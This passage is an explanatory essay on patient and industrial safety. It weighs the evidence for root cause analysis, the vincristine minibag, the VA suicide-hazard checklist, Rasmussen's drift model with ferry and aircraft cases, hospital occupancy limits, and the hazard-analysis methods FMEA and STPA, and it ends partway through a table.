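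The Joint Commission says that such accidents have become less frequent in the United States, mostly because of the minibag. It gives no rates, and a rate based on so few cases would be unreliable. The pattern of cases is better evidence. If half of all doses had come in bags, and bags were no safer than syringes, the chance that ten accidents would all involve syringes would be about one in a thousand. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because hospitals that adopt bags early may be more careful in other ways, and many of the deaths date from before bags were common. Still, together with the mechanics of the bag, the pattern is a good reason to believe that the bag works.

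The strong action, diluting vincristine in a minibag, spread very slowly. An article by ISMP's president and colleagues recommended dilution in 2001. In 2012, only about half of American cancer clinics either used a minibag or waited for confirmation that the spinal injection was over before sending out the vincristine. By 2021, 94% of hospitals told ISMP that they fully complied, a year after the US Food and Drug Administration had deleted the syringe from the drug's official instructions. Elsewhere, 31% of the centres in a 2015 survey of pharmacists in 42 countries still used syringes. Their most common reasons were speed and a fear that the drug would leak out of the vein into the surrounding tissue, though such leaks turned out to be very rare. The minibag is a physical barrier at the bedside, but it depends on pharmacy staff choosing to follow the policy of using it.

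Incompatible connectors address a different cause. Spinal and intravenous equipment have long shared a universal fitting, the Luer connector, which *Inadvertent Epidural and Intravenous Line Swap* describes as the most widely used small connector on medical devices. In 2002, a hospital in Adelaide was developing a spinal connector that does not fit intravenous equipment, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. There is now an international standard for such connectors. With one, a doctor can't attach an ordinary syringe of vincristine to a spinal needle.

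But someone can still fill the correct spinal syringe from the wrong vial. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* discusses tranexamic acid, a drug against bleeding that staff can mistake for a local anaesthetic because the vials look alike. The paper recommends the new connectors but says they may not prevent that mix-up. The remedies for this hazard are different packaging, separate storage and, once again, careful checking.

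### Do patients come to less harm?

Vincristine shows that removing a cause can work. It doesn't show that the usual RCA, with its usual training session, does any good.

Two reviews seem to give opposite answers. Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety*, searched three databases up to the end of 2018 and found 21 studies of how useful root cause analysis (RCA) is in practice. Ten of the studies identified its recommendations as the main weakness. Only two could establish, to some extent, that patients had become safer. The reviewers concluded that RCA is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective measures in place.

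Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti (2022), in *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety*, looked only at interventions that followed from RCA recommendations in VA hospitals. All ten studies they found reported an improvement.

The reviews conflict less than they seem to. Many of the 21 studies in the first review counted recommendations or interviewed staff and didn't measure harm, so "two out of 21" does not mean that RCA failed 19 times. Peerally, Carr and colleagues also stress in *The problem with root cause analysis* that RCA is a family of tools, not one technique, so a review that pools them reveals little about any one version. The conclusion that RCA identifies causes well is no better supported than the other conclusions, because investigators can agree on a cause and still be wrong.

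The VA studies have the opposite problem. All ten looked back at changes already made, and they used different methods to judge success. People are more likely to write up a project that seems to have worked, so ten successes out of ten may reflect what gets published more than how well RCA works. The studies also leave out every recommendation that nobody acted on.

PSNet describes a 2013 study in which VA hospitals that carried out fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of adverse events than those that carried out more. The investigations may have made the difference, but a hospital with enough staff and interested managers is likely to investigate more and also to harm fewer patients, even if its investigations achieve nothing.

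In *Factors influencing patient safety in Sweden*, 66% of safety officers rated root cause and risk analyses as very important for the level of safety their region had reached. They know the work well, but many of them presumably do these analyses as part of their job, which may have biased their ratings.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Most of the evidence comes from comparing harm before and after a change. Hospitals can get this comparison wrong in three ways, even if they count honestly.

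Organizations tend to act after a bad run, and bad runs usually end by themselves. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 100 identical hospitals each average two serious falls a year. By chance alone, about five of them will have five or more falls in a given year. Those five carry out a root cause analysis and retrain their nurses. The next year they average two falls again, so together they can report a drop of 60% or more, even though the training had no effect.

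Harm may also have been falling already, because of better drugs, shorter stays or changes in who comes to hospital. A remedy introduced during such a decline will look successful even if it has no effect.

The last problem is that the number of incident reports depends on how often staff report events as well as how often events happen. Suppose harmful events on a ward fall from 100 a year to 80, while staff come to trust the reporting system and report 50% of events instead of 30%. Reports then rise from 30 to 40, so the ward looks worse even though it has become safer. Reports can also fall while harm rises, if staff stop reporting because they fear blame or never hear back.

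Reporting also distorts claims that RCA has failed. Kellogg and colleagues found that surgical teams kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years they studied, despite an RCA each time. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that weak remedies were to blame. But they counted events rather than events per operation, at a hospital that performed about 35,000 operations a year. The repeated cases show that the remedies did not end the problem, but they could have occurred even if the rate was falling.

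### The best case: safer psychiatric wards

The most persuasive success began with RCA reports on suicides in VA hospitals. A VA team read the reports together and saw that ward design played a part in most attempts and deaths, because fixtures in the rooms gave patients a means of harming themselves. A group of nurses, doctors, engineers, architects and others wrote the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist, a guide to finding and removing such fixtures. In November 2007 the VA required hospitals with wards for suicidal patients to adopt it, and staff began inspecting those wards every three months. Mills, Watts and colleagues report in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals* that 113 facilities found 7,642 hazards and had dealt with 5,834 of them by the end of the first year.

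The checklist came from reconstructing past deaths, but staff use it to look for hazards in rooms where nobody has died. Because the team studied many cases together, it is less likely to have built a rule on one odd event.

Watts, Shiner and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, counted 24 suicides on these wards before the checklist was introduced and five between then and October 2015. The rate fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions. The improvement lasted, with one suicide from 2011 onwards. The researchers note that the effects of many mental health programmes fade, and suggest that this one lasted because it changed buildings instead of relying on training.

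The rate in their yearly figures was already falling. It averaged 5.4 in 2001–2003 and 3.3 in 2004–2007, and was down to 2.4 in the last year before the checklist. Any estimate of the checklist's effect therefore depends on what the rate would have been without it. The table gives three guesses at the number of suicides without the checklist, calculated from the yearly rates and the average of about 78,000 admissions a year. The actual number was five.

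| Assumption about the rate without the checklist | Expected suicides, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|
| It stays at the earlier average of 4.2 | About 26 |
| It keeps falling by about 12% a year, as before | About 10 |
| It keeps falling by 0.5 a year, as before, until it reaches zero | About 5 |

The simple before-and-after comparison rests on the first assumption, under which the checklist saved about 21 lives. Under the last assumption it saved none, but that assumption is hard to believe because rates like this seldom fall to zero in a straight line. The middle assumption seems the fairest. If the expected number were really ten, five or fewer would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

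The result also depends on the year the count starts. Three of the five deaths came in 2008, while hospitals were still removing the hazards, which is a good reason to leave that year out. Counting from 2009 gives two deaths where the middle assumption predicts about eight, and chance would produce a count that low only about 1% of the time. But an analyst who picks the starting year after seeing the results can too easily pick one that exaggerates the drop in deaths.

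Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the earlier figures cover seven years and the whole country, and the VA introduced the checklist when the rate was low by its own standards. Reporting is also less of a concern than usual, since an inpatient's death is hard to overlook, but Watts and colleagues counted suicides from RCA reports and acknowledge that some may be missing. They also can't rule out that the wards admitted less severely ill patients in later years, or that some patients died after discharge instead.

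Results from other countries are mixed. *Suicide in Psychiatric Inpatients* found that the suicide rate in Austrian hospitals fell by about two-thirds over some twenty years, from 132 to 45.7 per 100,000 admissions, much more steeply than the general suicide rate in the surrounding region. Similar precautions may have caused the fall, or inpatient suicide may have been declining for wider reasons. In the UK, where prevention has also concentrated on the ward environment, *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions to reduce self-harm* reports that inpatient suicide rates have not changed since 2016. The remaining deaths may have causes that changes to a room cannot remove.

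The checklist probably saved lives, but it probably caused only part of the drop from 4.2 to 0.74. It also needs upkeep. Patient Safety Solutions describes a later inpatient suicide after which inspectors found many problems with the ward environment and with how staff assessed it.

### Poor reconstruction or weak remedies?

If investigations fail mostly because teams misread the past, hospitals should investigate better or, as Flach suggests, rely less on the past. But a better account of the accident won't help much if the main problem is that teams understand what happened well enough and then just prescribe more training.

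The National Health Service (NHS) in England used to have to investigate every serious incident, generally by root cause analysis (RCA). In March 2020 NHS England launched a new framework. Under it, hospitals can investigate fewer incidents and are expected to study how people, tasks, tools, surroundings, the organisation and outside pressures affect one another. Challinor and colleagues compared reports from before and after one large mental health trust adopted the framework in 2023. They used all seven of the new systems-based reports from a 12-month period and a random seven of the 28 RCA reports from an earlier 12-month period.

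Two of the researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight points. The systems-based reports averaged 2.0 for involving the people affected, including families, against 0.86 for the RCA reports. They averaged 2.0 against 1.14 for using a systems approach, and 1.86 against 1.0 for their recommendations. They also scored somewhat higher for treating human error as a symptom of a wider problem, but with so few reports that difference could easily be chance.

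The remedies changed much less. Most solutions in both sets of reports were administrative controls, the least effective category on the researchers' scale. Reminding staff of a policy or standard made up 16% of the solutions in the RCA reports and 19% in the systems-based ones. The RCA reports included two changes to the physical environment, one of which was lockers for patients' or staff's mobile phones, and the systems-based reports included none. The systems-based reports contained more solutions, about 19 each compared with eight in the RCA reports, which gives a trust more to do, but the solutions are not necessarily more effective.

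Seven reports of each kind from one trust are weak evidence, because a single unusual report can change an average considerably and the trust may have changed in other ways between the two periods. The trust also did a quarter as many investigations under the new framework, so each team may have had more time. The scoring criteria match the framework's guidance, so higher scores show that investigators followed it, but not that they understood the incidents better. The researchers did not measure whether patients came to less harm.

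Even so, these results and Hong Kong's figures suggest that a better investigation does not by itself produce a better remedy. Hong Kong's panels traced 49% of root causes to the system and 46% to staff behaviour, yet 82% of the recommendations were weak, so blaming staff can't be the only reason for weak remedies. The way causes were classified explains part of this mismatch, because "system" causes include a lack of training, for which training is the obvious remedy. Without those causes, the system's share drops to 32%.

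The two failures also make each other worse. In one Hong Kong case, a patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic. The panel blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but did not say what had been unclear, and recommended telling other staff about the incident. Kwok and colleagues wanted the panel to find out how the conversation broke down and then change it. Without that detail, the panel had nothing specific to redesign. Shallow investigations also occur outside Hong Kong. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* (2025) still found a focus on individual actions in a set of Australian investigations.

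Hindsight bias may contribute to this, but Kwok and colleagues point to simpler reasons: panels without training in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and procedures) and the difficulty of organising large improvements. The last general RCA training in Hong Kong's hospitals had been in 2009, and panels had eight weeks to report. PSNet adds that many American hospitals came to use RCA mainly to satisfy their accreditors.

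Authority also affects which remedies are possible. The strong remedies for vincristine and for the psychiatric wards came from people who could see many cases and make changes that applied to everyone. A panel reviewing one death in one hospital could recommend a minibag for its own pharmacy, but only a national regulator could remove the syringe from the drug's instructions, which it did 52 years after the first reported death.

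## How does managing constraints work?

An error eliminator removes the causes of accidents one by one. Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer whose book with Svedung was Flach's example of safety management, thought this often leaves the main problem in place. His explanation, based on decades of research into industrial risk, is that people under ordinary pressure gradually use up their margin of safety without noticing (Rasmussen, 1997, *Risk management in a dynamic society*).

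### A space with three boundaries

No instruction settles every detail of a job, so the people doing it still choose the pace, the order of some steps and the shortcuts. Rasmussen pictures all the ways they could work as a space, and the way they are working today as a point in it. The space has three boundaries: a financial one, past which the organisation loses too much money to survive; a workload one, past which the staff have more work than they can or will do; and a safety one, past which the work is no longer safe and an accident may follow.

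The point is always moving a little, because someone is off sick or tries a quicker method. Rasmussen compares this to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random movement alone would have no overall direction, but managers push the work away from economic failure by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures drive the work towards the remaining boundary, that of safe performance. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while someone keeps it going.

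People get plenty of warning near the first two boundaries, since the accounts show a loss and staff feel exhausted. They get much less near the third. A hazardous system usually has several layers of defence, so when someone bypasses one, nothing happens. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on whether people elsewhere have bypassed theirs, which the person taking it can't see. The defences can therefore weaken for years before a normal variation in somebody's work sets off an accident.

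### Why removing one cause may not help

Rasmussen concludes that if a safety measure had prevented the "root cause" of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off at another time.

Suppose ten different events could each set off an accident at a plant, and each has a 1% chance of happening per year. The total risk is about 10% a year. If an investigator removes one of these events, the risk falls to about 9%. But if the plant is still under the same pressure to save money, and this gradually raises the chance of each remaining event to 1.1%, the total risk returns to about 10%.

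But suppose one event accounts for 9 of the 10 percentage points. Removing it cuts the risk to 1%, and the other nine events would have to become ten times as likely to bring the risk back to 10%.

Rasmussen's argument depends on three assumptions: many routes lead to the accident and none dominates, the pressures continue after the investigation, and the remedy leaves people room to give in to those pressures. The first and third do not hold for vincristine. The drug was in a syringe in all the reported cases, and the remedy is to put it in a minibag, which is difficult to inject into a spine however rushed the staff are.

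### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Rasmussen's main example is a British ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. In March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. An investigator looking for an error could stop at the crew member who should have closed the doors.

Rasmussen instead drew a chart of decisions that people in different parts of the business had made at different times. The chart consists of short labels, so the reasons in the right-hand column below are plausible interpretations of those labels.

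| Part of the business | What the chart records | Likely local reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Ship design** | The shipyard adds equipment, and so weight | The ship can do more |
| **Cargo** | Truck companies routinely bring excess loads | Each crossing carries more freight |
| **Passengers** | The ferry takes excess numbers | The company sells more tickets |
| **Harbours** | Calais and Zeebrugge have their own berth designs | Each port builds for its own traffic |
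| **Scheduling** | Managers move the *Herald* to Zeebrugge and press for time | The ship goes where the company needs it and keeps to the timetable |
| **On board** | The captain and crew adapt their plans, working patterns and rules of thumb | The ship leaves on time |

The extra weight made the ship less stable. After the move to Zeebrugge, the crew had to take on ballast water at the front so that the ramp could reach the upper vehicle deck, which left the bow lower in the water. Each decision used up some of the safety margin, and nobody in any one department could see how much the others had used. Rasmussen points out that an analyst can easily list the dangerous combinations after the accident, but the people making the daily decisions very likely could not see them.

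Some of these decisions were hardly reasonable, since taking too many passengers is wrong whatever other departments do. The chart also doesn't show how much each factor mattered. The open doors probably mattered far more than everything else on it, because an overloaded ferry with its doors shut would probably have reached England. A warning lamp on the bridge could have told the captain that the doors were open. Both of Flach's camps could count the lamp as an example of their own approach, because it removes a cause and makes a limit visible.

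The *Estonia*, another ferry with an open vehicle deck, capsized in the Baltic in 1994 after heavy seas tore off the outer part of its bow. Water reached the vehicle deck even though nobody had forgotten to close a door. The accident shows that a hazard can remain after one of its causes is removed. It doesn't show one company drifting to the same boundary by another path, because this was a different ship with a different operator.

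Rasmussen thinks managing constraints can replace eliminating causes for some accidents but not all. When the course of an accident depends heavily on circumstances, he writes, protection has to come from eliminating the causes that release the hazard. One of his examples is the capsizing of roll-on roll-off ferries like the *Herald*.

### Drift in figures

Rasmussen says that court reports on the *Herald*, Chernobyl, and the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough all show a steady migration towards the accident under pressure to cut costs. He gives no measurements of that migration, but Dekker gives some in *Why we need new accident models* for Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000.

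A long screw and a nut moved the horizontal part of the aircraft's tail up and down. Without enough grease, the thread inside the nut wears away, and if the thread fails, the pilots can't control the aircraft's pitch. In the mid-1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. Airlines, regulators and the manufacturer then revised the maintenance rules several times.

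| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (every eight months, with no limit on hours) |

From 1985 on, no single step lengthened the interval by more than about 60%, but by the end it was at least seven times as long as the original. Dekker argues that each step made sense to the people who took it. They could immediately measure how much money a longer interval saved, but not how much it reduced safety, and every uneventful flight seemed to confirm that they were right.

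The screw from the wreck showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any. An error eliminator would want to know why the mechanic did not grease it properly. But longer service intervals had also used up the margin that would once have absorbed the mistake. If a mechanic misses one service, the screw runs for 600 hours without fresh grease on a 300-hour schedule, but for 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour schedule.

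Incident reports would not have revealed this drift, because people report departures from normal practice, and normal practice kept changing. The airline also tested the screw for wear, at first every 2,500 hours and eventually about every 9,550. Before 1985, Dekker notes, a mechanic could have reported a missed 2,500-hour test as an incident, but by 1996 the official schedule no longer required a test at that interval. In such a case, an organisation that learns only from incidents has nothing to investigate until the crash.

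### What a safety manager has to do

Rasmussen considers two common ways of keeping work away from the boundary and finds both inadequate. Engineers can widen the margin, but people tend to adapt by using the extra room. Managers can run campaigns to make staff more careful, but they have to keep running them because the opposing pressure never stops. He thinks it more promising to identify the boundaries explicitly, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people learn to cope near them, though someone also has to watch the pressures that push work toward the boundaries.

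On the Alaska aircraft, engineers had already found one boundary. The nut could stay in service as long as the play between nut and screw was no more than 0.040 inches. They didn't know how fast the thread would wear once the play reached that limit.

Plotting the measurements over time could have made the boundary visible. But the technicians never had to record them, and even the manufacturer had shown no interest in them. When the airline last tested the screw, in 1997, the play was exactly 0.040 inches, and the rules did not make clear what to do next.

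Coping near the boundary would have required spare parts, but the Oakland workshop had none in stock. After six days, and a second test that gave a better result, the airline returned the aircraft to service with the old nut.

To watch the pressures, someone would have had to compare each new greasing interval with the original 300 hours instead of with the previous interval. It is hard to say whose job that was. Rasmussen wants organisations to settle this in advance by listing everyone whose decisions affect a hazard and asking whether each has clear goals, up-to-date information, and the skill and will to act on it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) turns similar questions into a formal method.

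### Displays that show the limits

Engineers have worked hardest at making boundaries visible in control rooms. A conventional display shows one reading for each sensor, so the operator has to work out how the readings relate. Ecological interface design, which Rasmussen developed with the engineer Kim Vicente, shows those relationships on the screen.

If more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level has to rise. A conventional display shows inflow, outflow and level as three separate numbers. An ecological display might join them in a single shape that looks wrong whenever they are inconsistent. If the level stays flat while inflow exceeds outflow, the operator can see that water is escaping, even through a leak that no designer anticipated and that therefore has no alarm.

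Vicente and Rasmussen, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, add that a display should support reasoning without forcing operators to reason harder than the task requires. They should be able to handle routine work by habit or simple rules and still have what they need to solve a new problem.

Vicente's thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, describes its experiment as the first to compare an ecological interface with another interface. The task was to run a simulated plant with two reservoirs. One interface showed the physical equipment, and the other also showed its functions.

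Results from other fields are mixed. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* cites experiments by Lee and colleagues in which an ecological driving display made drivers' judgements more accurate and confident, and helped them understand a situation faster when they could only glance at it. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that projecting a virtual shadow worked better as a warning than drawing a box around the pedestrian.

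*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a test of a new anaesthesia display in which three of the people using it missed a simulated loss of blood that everyone using the conventional monitor recognised. Eye tracking showed that people relied on the new display as their main source of information almost half the time, and eight of them didn't use the conventional monitor at all. Jungk and colleagues, who ran the test, then rearranged the display and removed temperature and fluid management, which had interested hardly anyone.

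A display like this makes some constraints more prominent and so draws attention away from others. If the designer emphasizes the wrong ones, the user may be worse off than with plain numbers. Flach, who works in this field, reviewed its first three decades with Kevin Bennett in *Ecological Interface Design* (2019) and saw value in it. But these experiments measured how well people judged simulated situations, not how many accidents happened in real plants, cars or operating theatres.

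### When a hospital "goes solid"

Hospitals have boundaries too, and *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens when a whole hospital reaches one. At a large American hospital, surgeons were finishing a routine operation on patient A, who could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room, waiting for a bed in intensive care. Patient C had that bed and was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but patient D still had the ward bed. Patient D was ready to go home, but the relative collecting him was late.

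The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Staff paired each operation with a patient they expected to discharge, and senior managers helped make moment-to-moment decisions about beds. In another case, surgeons cancelled an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic, because an intensive care bed they had counted on did not become free.

The term "going solid" comes from nuclear slang for a steam boiler that has filled completely with water, which suddenly makes it much harder to control. In a hospital, one unit's problems normally stay in that unit because others have some slack. Once every unit is full, a small delay in one affects all the rest. In Rasmussen's model, the operating point starts to make much bigger jumps. A hospital that was steady but close to the boundary can then cross it because of an event that would not have mattered a month earlier.

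Cook and Rasmussen also explain how staff lose track of where the boundary is. An organisation has its own idea of how far it can safely go, usually stricter than the real limit. When people go a little further and nothing happens, the organisation comes to see that as safe. It becomes more cautious again after a well-publicised accident.

Staff in a full hospital also have reasons to hide what little slack they have. A nurse may exaggerate how ill the patients are to get more help, or say that a free bed is still being cleaned. Each trick protects one unit but gives managers a false picture of the hospital. A display of free beds would not solve this, because the same staff supply its figures.

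*Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) applies the idea of migration to rules. The usual response to a deliberate violation is to reprimand whoever committed it. Amalberti and colleagues think violations can't be eliminated, because they are partly how people adapt to changing conditions. A violation also requires a rule, so a system with many protective rules may have more violations than errors and still be very safe.

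Amalberti and colleagues would manage violations differently at different stages. Managers can relax a rule that gets in the way of the work, have colleagues check one another more closely, or restrain the few individuals who are dangerous. More training, the usual remedy in Hong Kong's reports, won't help much if staff break a rule because they can't follow it on a busy day. But Amalberti and colleagues offer a framework without testing it in a trial, and managers who apply it still have to decide which violations are harmless adaptation and which are drift.

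### Can anyone find the boundary before an accident?

Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary lies. If so, the safety manager depends on hindsight almost as much as the error eliminator does. Rasmussen thought that engineers could work out the boundaries of well-structured systems, such as power plants, by analysing the design. For more loosely structured systems, which would include most hospitals, he called finding the boundaries an open research problem.

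Statistics can partly solve this problem. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) studied 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions in 83 German hospitals. They estimated that occupancy had no effect on deaths until 92.5% of beds were in use, after which deaths rose. They attributed 78 of the 4,247 deaths to overcrowding, or one in seven deaths among patients who experienced occupancy above that level.

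Their explanation fits Rasmussen's picture. As a department fills up, managers call in extra staff and cancel planned admissions, and doctors and nurses work harder. Once these reserves run out, staff cut corners and make more mistakes because of stress. Hospitals commonly plan for an average occupancy of 85 to 90%, which is only a few percentage points below the boundary.

If the boundary is real, neighbouring hospitals can save lives by sharing patients. Suppose one hospital is at 98% occupancy and another of the same size is at 86%. Evening out the load would put both at 92%, just below the boundary. If the risk rose steadily with every extra patient, sharing would only transfer deaths from one hospital to the other. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that sharing would have prevented 34% of the deaths from overcrowding.

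These results come from records, not an experiment. In a crowded hospital, doctors may send the healthiest patients home early, which leaves sicker ones behind and raises the death rate even if care is just as good. The researchers adjusted for this, but no such adjustment is certain. The boundary also differs between hospitals, so managers can't use 92.5% everywhere. Niggli reports in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* that smaller Swiss hospitals reach their limit at much lower occupancy. Kuntz and colleagues still relied on hindsight, because they needed thousands of deaths to find the boundary, but a manager can now act on the figure before the next patient dies.

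### Is drift testable?

Drift is harder to test than the existence of a boundary. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a series of small steps that led to it. If there has been no accident, a believer in drift can say that the work has not reached the boundary yet. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it does not explain why either one occurred.

Hindsight bias makes this worse. Dekker picked the greasing schedule because the screw failed. Airlines have lengthened the intervals for many other parts as they gained experience, and most of those parts never caused a crash. To show that drift predicts accidents, researchers would have to choose a measure in advance, such as how far each interval has moved from the original advice, and compare parts that failed with parts that didn't. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged that there were few research results on how an organisation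 moves towards or away from the boundary.

Kuntz and colleagues tested one part of the model, the claim that a boundary exists. They could have refuted it by finding that deaths rise evenly with occupancy, or not at all. They did not test whether hospitals move towards the boundary over the years.

### Do people use up the margin?

There is some evidence that added capacity or safety gets used up. Healthcare managers interviewed for *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows* said that whenever a hospital adds beds and staff, patients soon fill the added capacity and occupancy returns to its old level. Rasmussen cites similar effects on the road, where drivers with anti-lock brakes used up some of the added safety. Cook and Rasmussen expect the same of information technology in hospitals.

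This is awkward for safety management, because people who can see a boundary know exactly how close they can go. Rasmussen accepts that they will go closer, but argues that working near a known boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that shrinks unpredictably, and that it is also more efficient. That is plausible where the boundary is sharp and people can measure their distance from it, as with the play in a nut, but much less convincing for a hospital department whose own limit might be 85% or 95%.

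However, people use up a margin only when they gain something from it, such as speed or money. Nobody gained anything from the dangerous fixtures that the American veterans' hospitals removed from their psychiatric wards, so there was little pressure to put them back. There is pressure to fill extra hospital beds, because there is always another patient who needs one. Kuntz and colleagues suggest keeping extra staff on call and bringing them in only when occupancy reaches the tipping point. They estimate that this would prevent as many deaths as permanent staffing at 43% lower cost. This margin would also be harder to use up, as long as managers don't count the on-call staff when they plan an ordinary week.

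## Can hazards be found before anything has failed?

Kuntz and colleagues needed the records of more than 4,000 deaths to find the point at which a crowded hospital becomes dangerous. A hospital about to buy a new kind of infusion pump has no such records. The pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets, and a wrong rate can kill. Engineers have several methods for finding such hazards in advance, and researchers have tested some of them by having different teams analyze the same system.

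### Scoring the ways a step can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to hospitals from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s, according to Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A team of people with different jobs draws the process as a flowchart and lists how each step can go wrong, why, and with what effect. The team then scores every failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection (how hard it is to notice in time). It multiplies the scores:

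risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team works on the failures with the highest scores first. Suppose it has listed two failures of the pump. In one, a valve sticks open and a whole bag of morphine runs into the patient, which the team scores as 9 × 2 × 5 = 90. In the other, the pump gives false low-battery warnings and a nurse has to keep coming to silence it, which the team scores as 3 × 6 × 5 = 90. Both failures get the same priority, even though the first can kill the patient and the second is an annoyance.

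They tie because the team has multiplied ranks as if they were quantities. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad. If the scale had put such a death at 10 instead of 9, the valve would score 100 and move to the top of the list, even though the pump was the same.

In the hospitals Shebl studied, scores on the occurrence scale were not proportional to how often failures happened. A score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 8 to 9 therefore makes a failure about nine times as frequent, but raises its risk priority number by only an eighth.

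Small changes in a score can also have odd effects. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, two failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, where the first number is severity, both come to 192. Adding one point of severity to each raises the milder failure to 256 but the more serious one to only 216.

A team can avoid these problems by not multiplying the scores. It can deal with every potentially fatal failure first, whatever its other scores, or use a grid that gives each combination of severity and likelihood a colour. A frequent annoyance then no longer ranks equally with a potentially fatal failure, though the scores are still opinions.

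### Two teams, two lists

A better way of ranking failures doesn't help with the ones the team never listed. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Working separately, both teams used FMEA to analyse how staff give two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the same main steps, which also matched what a researcher saw while following pharmacists on the wards. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

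Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate the number of fish in a pond. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch. Each hospital team found about a third of the failures the other found. If that means each found about a third of all the failures, the total is about 150. Together the teams named 83 different failures, so more than 60 would still be missing. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to spot the obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

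Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with incident reports from the previous three years. They found 22 relevant reports, 13 of which described a kind of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were about missed doses, the most common kind of report, which neither team had thought of. Perhaps a team that asks how each step could go wrong tends to overlook the possibility that someone skips the step altogether.

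The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. A single failure that happened monthly would produce 36 events in three years, more than all the relevant reports together. Either the teams overestimated the risk or staff reported only a small part of what happened, and the study doesn't show which.

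In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. Five others with matching jobs spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the work asking questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"

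The FMEA group identified 72 risks and the SWIFT group 61. If partial matches count as half, each group found only about a third of the other's risks. None of the twelve risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap that there were about 190 risks, of which the two groups together had found about 110.

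The groups differed in their members, their method and the time they had, so the study can't show that FMEA is the better method. Shebl's two teams disagreed about as much while using the same method, so much of the disagreement may come from who was on each team.

The service already knew from earlier root cause analyses that communication with family doctors and other services was a major weakness. Both of Potts's groups also left this problem almost entirely off their lists, because the diagram they worked from covered only steps under the service's own control.

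One way to find hazards that one analyst would miss is to have several people work separately and then combine their lists. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individual analysts' results matched an expert analysis poorly, but their pooled results matched it significantly better. The study measured agreement with that expert analysis, which two of the paper's authors had written, rather than with later accidents.

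*The evaluation of methods for the prospective patient safety hazard analysis* compared three methods on ward oxygen therapy and ended with 186 hazards, almost all of which could lead to death, especially in combination. A ward manager can't fix 186 hazards at once, and knowing that nearly all of them could be fatal doesn't help much in choosing where to begin.

### An overdose in which nothing breaks

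An FMEA team starts with a step or part that fails. The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended, so she looks first at how a system is controlled. In her account, people and machines keep a system safe by giving commands and watching the results. Each relies on a model of what is happening, and a command can be dangerous if that model is wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such commands in advance.

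The team begins by naming the *losses* it wants to prevent, such as the death of a patient or a night of untreated pain. It then names the *hazards*, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard with the infusion pump is that morphine enters the patient faster than the doctor prescribed.

Next, the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The doctor instructs the nurse, the nurse sets the pump, and the pump drives the drug into the vein. The nurse gets information back from the pump's screen and the patient's condition. The team then considers four ways each command could be unsafe.

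| Unsafe control action | Example: the nurse's command to run the pump |
|---|---|
| **Nobody gives the command when the patient needs it** | The nurse changes the bag and forgets to restart the pump, leaving the patient in pain. |
| **Somebody gives the command when it is dangerous** | The nurse restarts the pump at the old rate after a change to a stronger solution. |
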